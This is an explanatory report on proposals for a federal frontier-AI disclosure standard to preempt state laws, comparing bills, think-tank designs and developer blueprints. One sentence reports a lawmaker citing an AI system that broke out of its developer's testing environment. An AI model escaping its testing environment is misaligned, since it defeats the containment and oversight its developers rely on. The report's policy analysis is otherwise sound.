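# Proposals to Replace State Frontier AI Laws with a Federal Disclosure Standard: How Think Tanks and Analysts Would Design the Exchange

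## Background: state frontier AI laws and how Congress can displace them

Frontier AI laws regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute requiring these companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large property damage. Congress has enacted no equivalent, and since 2025 its members have argued over whether to override state AI laws and what federal rule should replace them.

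Under the leading House proposals by 2026, developers would disclose to the public and to a federal agency how they handle severe risks. In exchange, Congress would preempt some state laws on the same subject, meaning that federal law would displace them. How much authority states would lose depends on which kind of preemption Congress uses and how far it extends.

### How federal law displaces state law

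The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law can displace state law. Courts recognize three ways this can happen. Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a given subject, as it did in 1978 for airline fares and routes. Field preemption occurs when courts infer that federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves states no room. The usual example is nuclear safety, where a state cannot impose its own radiation standards on a reactor. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law would frustrate the purpose of the federal one. The Supreme Court applied it in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) to stop a lawsuit over a car with no driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose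 among several kinds of restraint.

The House proposals on frontier AI use express preemption, so which state laws they displace depends heavily on their wording, some of which has no settled meaning. The proposals commonly exempt "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws such as negligence or fraud law that apply to AI only as they apply to everything else. For *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, looked for court decisions that would show what the phrase means for AI and found none that helped much. It expected a clear answer to take years.

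A federal rule can also be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher minimum. The Clean Air Act comes close to a ceiling for new cars. It bars states from writing their own emission standards, although California can obtain a federal waiver and other states can then copy its rules.

Suppose Congress requires a developer to publish its safety framework (a document describing how it tests for and limits catastrophic risks), and Illinois also requires an outside audit. If the federal law is a floor, Illinois can keep its audit requirement. If it is a ceiling that covers audits, Illinois loses the requirement even if the federal law doesn't include one. A moratorium on state law is the most extreme ceiling because it blocks state requirements without setting any federal ones.

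A president cannot displace state AI laws alone, because an executive order is not a statute, and a federal agency can preempt state law only through powers that Congress has given it. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, goes further and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That claim slightly overstates the limits on agencies, but an agency would first have to find a statute that gives it authority over AI models.

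### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 and takes effect at about the same time as New York's act.

The three laws have much in common, as a comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. All of them define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and use revenue to identify the "large" frontier developers, which have the most duties. A large developer must write and publish a safety framework. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, covering such things as its intended uses and their assessment of its risks. They must report critical safety incidents, such as the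 theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), to the state.

The laws differ mostly in enforcement and oversight. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations. New York and Illinois require large developers to keep current ownership filings with a state agency. California and Illinois require developers to tell employees about their whistleblower rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. California gives developers longer to report an incident than the other two. The biggest difference is in auditing. Only Illinois requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

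A developer that has written a framework for California has therefore done much of the work for the other two states. However, it cannot meet Illinois's audit requirement by submitting the same document.

### One national rule or many state ones

The case for a national rule starts from the fact that a company trains one model and offers it in every state. It cannot easily train or test that model one way for California and another for Illinois. Each new state law adds definitions, deadlines and filings, and where two states disagree, the stricter law can end up governing the whole country.

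Legislators of both parties make this argument. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on the subject, for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Obernolte, a California Republican and the bill's lead sponsor, promised developers "clear rules of the road". BSA, the software industry's trade group, pressed Congress for the same clarity in *Preemption With Precision* (2026). President Trump made the argument in terms of national power in his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, calling American dominance in AI an imperative and warning that "excessive state regulation thwarts this imperative", as quoted in ML Strategies' *AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* (2026).

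The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act did not estimate the cost of the patchwork in their announcement, and three state statutes with common definitions are weak evidence that it is large. The argument is stronger as a prediction that state laws will diverge. Illinois has already gone beyond California by adding audits. Virginia enacted a law in 2026 that orders a study of a different system, in which private bodies called independent verification organizations would check developers under a government license. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that states and foreign governments were converging on the broad outline of frontier regulation but still disagreed on key definitions and scope. Developers therefore have some reason to worry about what the other forty-seven states might enact.

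Defenders of state law reply that states act because Congress does not, and the record so far supports them. Members of Congress have introduced AI bills on chatbots, elections, defense and much else, but the Future of Privacy Forum saw "limited movement toward enacted legislation". *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, published by the law firm K&L Gates in May 2026, similarly reports that expectations for AI are becoming firmer through agencies, procurement, standards and state law, largely outside Congress. The CSIS study finds the states' work valuable even if Congress does act, because states serve as "laboratories of democracy" and try out approaches that a federal law can borrow.

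Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, argued against displacing state laws for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Other defenders of state law accept a federal standard but fear a gap between the old rules and the new. In reactions collected in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal to date but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers. If state duties lapsed on the first day, developers could spend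 those months under a federal system whose rules were unfinished.

The two sides are partly arguing about different situations. Critics of a patchwork of state laws assume that a federal rule exists or soon will, and ask why anyone needs fifty more. Defenders of state laws assume that there is no federal rule. If Congress enacted one about as demanding as California's, much of the disagreement would go away. The two sides would still disagree about whether the federal rule should be a ceiling or a floor, which would let states add requirements later if a new kind of risk appeared and Congress was slow to respond.

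### From a moratorium to an exchange

Supporters of preemption tried first to displace state law without replacing it. The main steps since then:

- July 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The proposal had begun at ten years, and a compromise version ran for five.
- November 2025: House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense authorization bill, as Alvarez described. Its prospects looked no brighter than in July, by the account in Transformer's *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round*.
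- December 11, 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. Trump also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.
- March 20, 2026: The White House issued a legislative framework that urged Congress to adopt one federal rulebook, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explained to the law firm's clients. It called for preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". According to Baker Donelson's *Emerging Federal AI Policy*, it would spare generally applicable laws, zoning of AI infrastructure and rules for a state's own use of AI.
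- Early June 2026: Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAAIA. It combined disclosure duties close to those in the state laws with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
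- July 23, 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a reworked version of the draft's frontier provisions with narrower preemption.
- September 2026: Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed the terms from a Reuters report. No text was public, and the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests.
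- October 7, 2026: Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for AI legislation that look to a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).
- November 2026: Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections, as reported by Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. The same month Trahan's office proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act, and an outline of a further bill, the SAFE AI Act, came out.
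- January 2027: Democrats take control of both chambers. On December 7, 2026, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thought that the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

The moratorium would have suspended state protections without providing federal ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to deploy. It therefore covered far more than frontier safety. Its backers put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, so they needed no Democratic votes. They still failed because they lost Republican support. The final margin somewhat overstates the opposition, since Cruz, the moratorium's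 main champion in the Senate, voted to strike it after a compromise collapsed. Still, Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, and they could not pass a preemption measure that lacked federal protections, even by the easiest route available.

The executive branch then tried to displace state AI laws without Congress, with mixed results. Its clearest success was against the Colorado AI Act, a broad AI statute rather than a frontier law. Jung (2026) describes the sequence in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The AI company xAI sued to block the act on April 9, 2026. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A federal court blocked enforcement three days after that, and the state's lawmakers moved to replace the act with a narrower law.

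Litigation can work quickly, but it challenges one statute at a time, and the government needs to find a legal flaw in each. Elsewhere, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and K&L Gates described important parts of the order as stalled.

Meanwhile, the risks of AI had become harder to ignore. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI, but according to Bullock, their statements and actions then shifted remarkably. By July, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, was defending the FRONTIER Act by citing an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment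 that same week. It would have been difficult that month to win support for a proposal that removed the state safety laws without replacing them.

The states had also unintentionally written text that Congress could use in a deal. GAAIA's disclosure duties closely track those in the California, New York and Illinois statutes, so Congress could offer the public protections already in state law and offer developers duties they were already preparing to meet. An ordinary bill needs sixty Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so supporters of preemption needed votes from both parties and had to offer something in exchange.

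The preemption clause in GAAIA, the sponsors' June draft, could have displaced all three frontier laws and others, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, considered GAAIA the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged it net-negative because of its sweeping preemption. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors returned with the FRONTIER Act, which by their own summary "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the subjects the bill itself regulates. Bullock then called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Trahan's office selected that quotation, along with a page of other favorable ones, but it still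 marks a change of position by one of the draft's more careful critics, after the sponsors had both narrowed the preemption clause and strengthened the auditing provisions.

The November election changes the terms again. If the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not pass before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought strong AI legislation much more likely after the vote and estimated that Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Even then, a Democratic bill would be four votes short of overcoming a Senate filibuster and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Democrats will therefore need some Republican senators and, in practice, the signature of Trump, whose White House has been asking for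 preemption since 2025.

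## The published blueprints and what each one exchanges

Researchers outside Congress began proposing terms for federal preemption in 2024, two years before Obernolte and Trahan released GAAIA. The earliest proposals would have preempted a whole category of state law without placing any federal duty on developers. Most later proposals would preempt less state law and require more of developers.

### 2024: preemption before any federal rule

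The first proposals responded to SB 1047, a bill California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have created a state regulator and required developers of the largest models to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause a mass-casualty event or vast damage to infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that year.

In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, published while the California Assembly was still considering the bill, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) urged Congress to bar states from enacting laws of this kind. Dean Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and Alan Rozenshtein teaches law at the University of Minnesota. They wanted Congress to preempt state regulation of AI models themselves: licenses, mandatory safety standards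 and, in most cases, liability for what users do with a model. States could still regulate particular uses of AI, such as in job searches, and decide what liability end users face.

Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California, with a $60 billion budget deficit, could hire people able to oversee such complex technology, and they expected a patchwork of state laws if other states followed. They considered representation the most fundamental issue. They argued that how much risk to accept from AI in exchange for its benefits is a national question, but most Americans can't vote in California, where most of the leading developers are based.

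They suggested three ways to write the law. Congress could forbid state rules that hinder the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It could reserve technical standards to federal agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Or it could restrict state liability rules to a rebuttable presumption that users are responsible for how they use a model. They defended the presumption with an analogy to cars. If a well-maintained car's brakes fail, people understand that the driver is usually not at fault, because they know what a working car should do. Nobody had an equally clear idea of what makes a general-purpose AI model reasonably safe, so they thought it too early to hold developers to a standard of reasonable safety.

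Ball and Rozenshtein paired none of this with a federal duty for developers. They did not rule out federal regulation of models, but they wanted the states to stop first so that the country had time for the debate. They suggested that Congress might be holding back on purpose, because a bipartisan Senate group chaired by Chuck Schumer had just recommended $32 billion for AI research and the enforcement of existing laws, with much less emphasis on regulating models. That inference is weak because a working group's report is not a vote. If neither Congress nor the states regulate, the developers decide how much risk the country accepts, and most Americans have no vote in that decision either.

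Ball also wrote a model bill with Van Linberg and a third co-author, who summarized it in the newsletter From the New World. The bill would have displaced state laws like SB 1047 and made the presumption of user responsibility a guiding principle for judges across the country. If a misused model harmed someone, the developer would take on or share responsibility only if the user could show that the model had failed. States could still legislate on fraud, deepfakes and AI in medicine because, the co-author explained, established industries prefer the rules they have and would fight a bill that displaced them. The public was supposed to benefit from freer research and publication, but developers would have no new obligations to the public.

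### Ball's 2025 draft: disclosure as the price

Ball then worked in the Trump administration, where he helped write an executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. He had left by October 2025, when he returned to preemption. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a complete draft statute that includes both preemption and disclosure requirements.

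Developers that spend heavily on frontier research would have to publish a safety framework. Developers of very widely used chatbots, and of language models made for children, would have to publish a model specification (a statement of how they intend the model to behave) with an annex on protecting minors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would enforce both duties and could write rules to fill in the details.

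In return, states could not place new obligations for three years on how developers build, test and release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. After that, states would regain this power, and developers would still have to disclose.

In *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay that introduced the draft, Ball openly described the disclosure duties as a modest burden that developers would bear in exchange for preemption. Most frontier developers already wrote safety frameworks. The framework duty also builds on California's SB 53, which Newsom had recently signed, so on frontier safety the public would gain mainly a federal enforcer and a somewhat fuller document. Requiring developers to publish model specifications would add more, because by Ball's account many companies already wrote them but only OpenAI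 published its own. He thought these documents dealt with the questions that concern families most, such as what a chatbot does when a child talks about self-harm.

The states would give up more than disclosure rules. Ball's draft has no federal rule on algorithmic pricing or discrimination, and it addresses mental health only in the annex's coverage of self-harm. On these three of the four subjects, state rules aimed at developers would be replaced by little or nothing. Ball relied instead on common law, consumer protection law and civil rights law, which would still apply to AI. A state could still restrict how its schools or therapists use AI, but it could not make a developer change a model just to serve customers there.

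States would also have no part in enforcing the federal duties. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the congressional sponsors of a national framework instead propose letting state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports and take enforcement action. A state would lose the power to write the rule but could still act when a developer broke it, which would matter if the federal enforcer lacked staff or interest.

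### How Ball's position moved

Between the two proposals, Ball seems to have become more worried about severe risks. In 2024 he and Rozenshtein called themselves more optimistic than the "doomers" but did not argue that the doomers were wrong. In 2025 he wrote that there was enough real-world evidence of AI meaningfully helping with cyberattacks and synthetic biology to justify modest action. He still opposed telling developers how to reduce those risks, and thought they should work that out themselves and tell the public what they were doing.

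Ball moved further on liability. The 2024 proposals would have restricted state liability law, but the 2025 draft relies on it. In the draft's opening findings, Congress would declare that tort law suits a rapidly evolving technology better than static regulation or licensing. Courts would consider how a developer distributed a model and who controlled it when the harm occurred, but neither fact would create a presumption for or against liability. These factors still reflect the earlier concern for open-weight developers. Ball called the shift a "change of heart" about the common law. It may not be permanent, since he added that a healthy AI industry might eventually need profound changes to liability.

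Preemption also shrank, from all state regulation of models with no end date to four subjects for three years. Politics was probably part of the reason. The Senate had rejected the moratorium that July, and Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that he had grown more doubtful about preemption's political prospects since leaving government. He has held throughout that lawmakers know too little about AI to write good rules for building it and should wait.

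### Settling the federal rule first

Other researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. A month before Ball's draft appeared, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) examined how Congress had handled earlier technologies in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They found that Congress does not usually displace state law without a federal replacement, and that working out the federal rule often shows which state powers need to be displaced. They also cited a Supreme Court holding that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme regulating the private actors involved. On that reading, a moratorium without such a scheme has a constitutional problem as well as a political one.

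They argue that the best time for preemption is after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before those laws become entrenched. Car emissions are an example. California issued the country's first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. Congress authorized federal limits in 1965 and overrode state limits, except California's, in 1967.

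By this measure, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought broad preemption of AI law unnecessary in September 2025. States had passed 107 AI laws the year before, but most dealt with narrow subjects such as AI-generated sexual images or political advertising, and only Colorado had imposed extensive duties on developers. They thought the case for federal action was strongest for model development, because it is a national industry and the federal government can attract expertise that states cannot. They considered transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection reasonable first steps, but left open who would enforce these rules and how long any preemption would last.

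The three state frontier laws enacted since then only slightly strengthen the case for acting, because a developer can comply with all of them at once.

In November 2025, *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) drew on a similar history to advise drafters that the state laws Congress displaces should match the federal rules it enacts, ideally almost one to one. If a federal bill protects whistleblowers at AI companies and requires transparency from frontier developers, it should displace state laws on those two subjects and leave others, such as rules on self-driving cars, in place. Congress may also choose to deregulate, as it did with airline fares, but only as a deliberate decision about a narrow subject that it understands.

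Bullock also expected the boundary between state and federal authority to keep moving. Nobody could have worked out the division for electricity in its first few years. Americans began using it at home in the 1880s, but Congress did not regulate interstate wholesale power until 1935, and states still license electricians.

Bullock praised Ball's draft for defining the categories of state law it would displace, and thought it struck roughly the right balance. But Bullock considered the mental health category much too broad and suggested that two years might be better than three, since ChatGPT was less than three years old at the time. This approval seems to conflict with Bullock's own rule, because Ball's draft offers a real federal counterpart for only one of its four subjects. Bullock's allowance for deliberate deregulation does not clearly resolve the conflict, since Ball was asking Congress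 to put off deciding whether the country needs rules on discrimination or pricing algorithms, not to decide that it needs none.

Ball and Bullock disagree about how Congress learns. Ball called his three years a "learning period" and hoped people would use the calm to think about what they want from AI. Bullock thinks lawmakers learn by watching state laws operate, which they cannot do if Congress has banned those laws. Colorado's AI Act gives Bullock some support, because its critics persuaded the state's leaders to reconsider it before it took effect. But Ball and Rozenshtein warned in 2024 that AI companies make investment decisions years in advance, so a bad rule can do lasting damage before anyone repeals it. That danger is greater for rules on how companies train models than for rules on what they publish, which are easier to reverse.

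Bullock argued in July 2026, when the GAAIA draft was under discussion, that a one-to-one exchange can leave the public better off even when the federal duties look much like the state ones. On this view, the Commerce Department could write detailed rules on the quality of safety frameworks and the independence of auditors, which state agencies lack the capacity to do. The federal government would also build expertise that it will need if AI becomes a serious national security problem. These gains require a department that wants to use its powers, and Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

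Some free-market groups moved toward a similar exchange after the White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* welcomed the framework but pointed out that it lacked transparency requirements, safety testing and whistleblower protection. The foundation urged Congress to standardize disclosure duties for frontier AI nationally. In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, the R Street Institute expected federal law to displace state rules mainly where they concern large frontier developers and their models, and to leave many other state policies untouched.

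### 2026: stronger federal checks, narrower preemption

By the summer of 2026, developers had reason to want protection from the federal government as well as from the states. On June 12, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public entirely, as Bullock recounted. The administration relied on powers that Congress had not designed for AI models, and it gave Anthropic no due process. A federal framework could now offer developers predictable federal treatment as well as relief from state law.

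Beier and MacCarthy (2026) made that offer in July in a Brookings Institution commentary, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. Every frontier model would need a federal license. To get one, the developer would undergo an audit by an approved independent auditor, who would use standards from a neutral technical agency such as NIST. The government would have a fixed time to object to an audit, as it does when it reviews large mergers, and after that the audit would count as approved. Serious violations would bring civil and criminal penalties. Congress would also hold the executive branch's export-control orders for AI to the same standards as the rest of the system.

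States would lose relatively little. Federal law would take over the most severe risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks, while state tort, privacy and consumer protection law would remain. Beier and MacCarthy also propose federal standards for loss of control over AI systems but, oddly, do not include that risk in the preemption. A state could apparently keep its own rules on loss of control while losing those on the other two risks, even though developers tend to cover all three in a single safety framework.

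Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, had asked for less in January. In The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, he called for binding federal standards but did not mention licenses. He considered California's SB 53 a good start that a similar federal law could later preempt. He insisted that states keep tort law and their authority over data centers, where their utility commissions and environmental agencies have decades of experience.

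Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed much stronger federal oversight in August and would displace less state law than anyone else. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years, and no outside standard stopped them. ARI reasons that making a company publish its safety framework does not guarantee much if the company can rewrite it at will.

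ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, principally written by Iskandar Haykel, would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every developer's framework and update them regularly without ever reducing the level of safety. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate, an idea ARI borrows from the Federal Reserve's continuous supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers could eventually take over much of the compliance checking, but only the government would judge whether a framework was adequate.

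Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI is automating their own research, much as public companies report to securities regulators. In an emergency, senior officials could halt the development or use of a model for 72 hours, and for longer only if they went to court.

In return, developers would get compliance equivalence from the states. A developer that meets a federal duty would also satisfy a state duty covering the same conduct, as long as the federal duty protects the public at least as well. Other state laws would stay in force, states could add stricter requirements, and compliance would not protect developers from lawsuits.

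This is a lopsided trade for state preemption. A developer would avoid some duplicate work but face a federal regime heavier than any state's, and Illinois could still add new demands the following year. The larger benefit is predictability. ARI contends that the administration regularly blocks model releases on unspecified criteria, and ARI's blueprint would replace this practice with published rules and judicial review. That might appeal to a company that has just had to withdraw a model, but it would not satisfy lawmakers who want a single national rule.

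The ARI and Ball proposals also differ in what expires. Under Ball's draft, only the preemption expires, while ARI's whole federal regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, leaving developers with whatever the states then required.

### What the developers themselves have offered

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a blueprint in June 2026, eight months after Ball's draft, and all of them went beyond disclosure. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes what the company calls "reverse federalism", in which states develop common rules first and Congress then adopts them nationally. Congress would start from the California, New York and Illinois laws, including Illinois's annual audits. It would add a compulsory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, once CAISI had the capacity, though CAISI could not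 block a model. Congress would also preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". OpenAI had been more critical of state law in March 2025, when it asked for federal protection from rules that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). By July 2026, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) was praising the three states for moving the country toward a common baseline. The CAISI evaluation would be a more substantial concession than adopting those states' laws. Adopting them would require little change from OpenAI, since CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice.

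Anthropic set stricter conditions for preemption. It had supported state transparency laws but wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer sufficient. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed regular public risk reports, review by independent evaluators and some way to block or deter the release of unsafe models. The framework would have Congress preempt state law only if Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and then only for the particular functions the federal regime took over. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors described their preemption clause in very similar terms a month later.

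Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) instead proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight, similar to the body that supervises American stockbrokers. Developers would publish safety frameworks, and outside auditors would check each year whether developers had followed them. Walker (2026) described these audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. On state law, Google's frontier proposals call only for the federal government to be the "lead jurisdiction" on national security.

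In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found that OpenAI's blueprint risks a gap in oversight. State law could lapse at once, while CAISI would need years to develop the evaluation methods and certify the assessors that the federal system depends on. AVERI later saw the same risk in the FRONTIER Act.

Ball's draft has a smaller version of this problem, because its preemption would begin on the day of enactment, while developers would have 180 days to publish their first documents. Anthropic's condition does not fully solve the problem, because a rigorous law can pass long before an agency is ready to enforce it. ARI's blueprint largely avoids the problem, because it would preempt a state duty only where an equivalent federal duty exists.

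### The designs compared

| Author and date | Federal duties on developers | State law displaced | Enforcer | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Rozenshtein, June 2024 | None | Regulation of AI models, including most developer liability for misuse | None | No end date |
| Fu and Phillips-Robins, September 2025 | Transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as first steps | Possibly state transparency rules; no broad preemption for now | Left open | Congress revisits the boundary over time |
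| Ball, October 2025 | Safety framework; model specification | New developer obligations on pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health | FTC | Preemption three years; duties permanent |
| Bullock, November 2025 | Whatever Congress chooses, such as transparency and whistleblower protection | Only laws on matching subjects, unless Congress deliberately deregulates | Left open | Perhaps two years |
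| Beier and MacCarthy, July 2026 | License based on independent audits | Rules on severe biological and cyber risks | A federal licensing body | Left open |
| ARI, August 2026 | Frameworks that meet federal standards; government examination; reports on automated research | None outright; federal compliance satisfies equivalent or weaker state duties | Federal regulator | Nine years for the whole regime |
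| OpenAI, June 2026 | Duties from the three state laws, plus evaluation by CAISI | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | CAISI evaluates but cannot block; penalties left open | Left open |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Testing, risk reports, independent evaluation and security | Only functions that a sufficiently strong federal law takes over | A federal agency | Left open |
| Google, June 2026 | Safety frameworks and annual audits | Not specified in its frontier proposals | Industry-funded regulator under federal oversight | Left open |

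## Choosing which developers are covered

All of these designs aim to cover a small number of companies. Because nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has trained and tested it, drafters have based coverage on four things that are easier to measure: the computing power used to train a model, spending on AI research and development, revenue, and the number of users.

Both House texts start from the same threshold as the three state laws, 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). In the state laws, crossing that threshold triggers the basic duties, and annual revenue above $500 million triggers the heavier ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the GAAIA draft, kept the $500 million threshold but set a revenue minimum for the basic duties too, a departure from the state laws that the Future of Privacy Forum noted.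 The FRONTIER Act dropped that minimum and added spending as a criterion. Ball does not use computing power as a criterion.

| Design | Test |
|---|---|
| Ball, safety framework | At least $1 billion of AI research and development spending over 36 months |
| Ball, model specification | At least 25 million monthly US users, averaged over 12 months, if minors may foreseeably use the product; or any language model designed primarily for children |
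| ARI | At least 10^26 operations, and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year |
| State laws, basic duties | More than 10^26 operations |
| State laws, large developers | The same, and more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| GAAIA, basic duties | More than 10^26 operations, and more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| GAAIA, large developers | The same, but with more than $500 million in revenue |
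| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | More than 10^26 operations |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The same, and over 36 months both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same, but with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending |

The FRONTIER Act figures come from the July text and may change. Trahan released only a summary of the November revisions, with the full text to follow, according to the press-release wire Targeted News Service.

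### What each measure captures

If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million. Few organizations can do this, and those that can must plan the run in advance. The main attraction of a compute test is thus that a developer knows before training starts whether the law will apply. ARI and both House texts therefore cover a developer as soon as it begins training a model of this size.

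ARI concedes, however, that computing power is "an imperfect proxy for capability". Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a model below the threshold may eventually match today's frontier models. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which can make the small model much stronger than is typical for its operation count.

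A compute test also applies model by model. If a leading company trains a strong model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act does not require the company's safety framework to cover that model, even though the company is clearly a frontier developer. Ball's spending test applies to the whole company, which must then state in its framework which models are covered and explain why any are left out.

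Spending on research shows which companies are seriously trying to build advanced AI, whether or not they have succeeded or sold anything, but it is hard to decide which spending should count. Ball counts spending recognized under standard American accounting rules (GAAP) and mostly attributable to frontier research, including staff, data and contractors but not general overhead. The FRONTIER Act counts whatever a company pays or incurs for AI development, including security and evaluation, however its accountants classify the money. The Act's wording is safer because a company that buys $2 billion of chips might spread the cost over several years in its accounts, and under Ball's wording its lawyers could argue about how much of the purchase belongs in the past 36 months.

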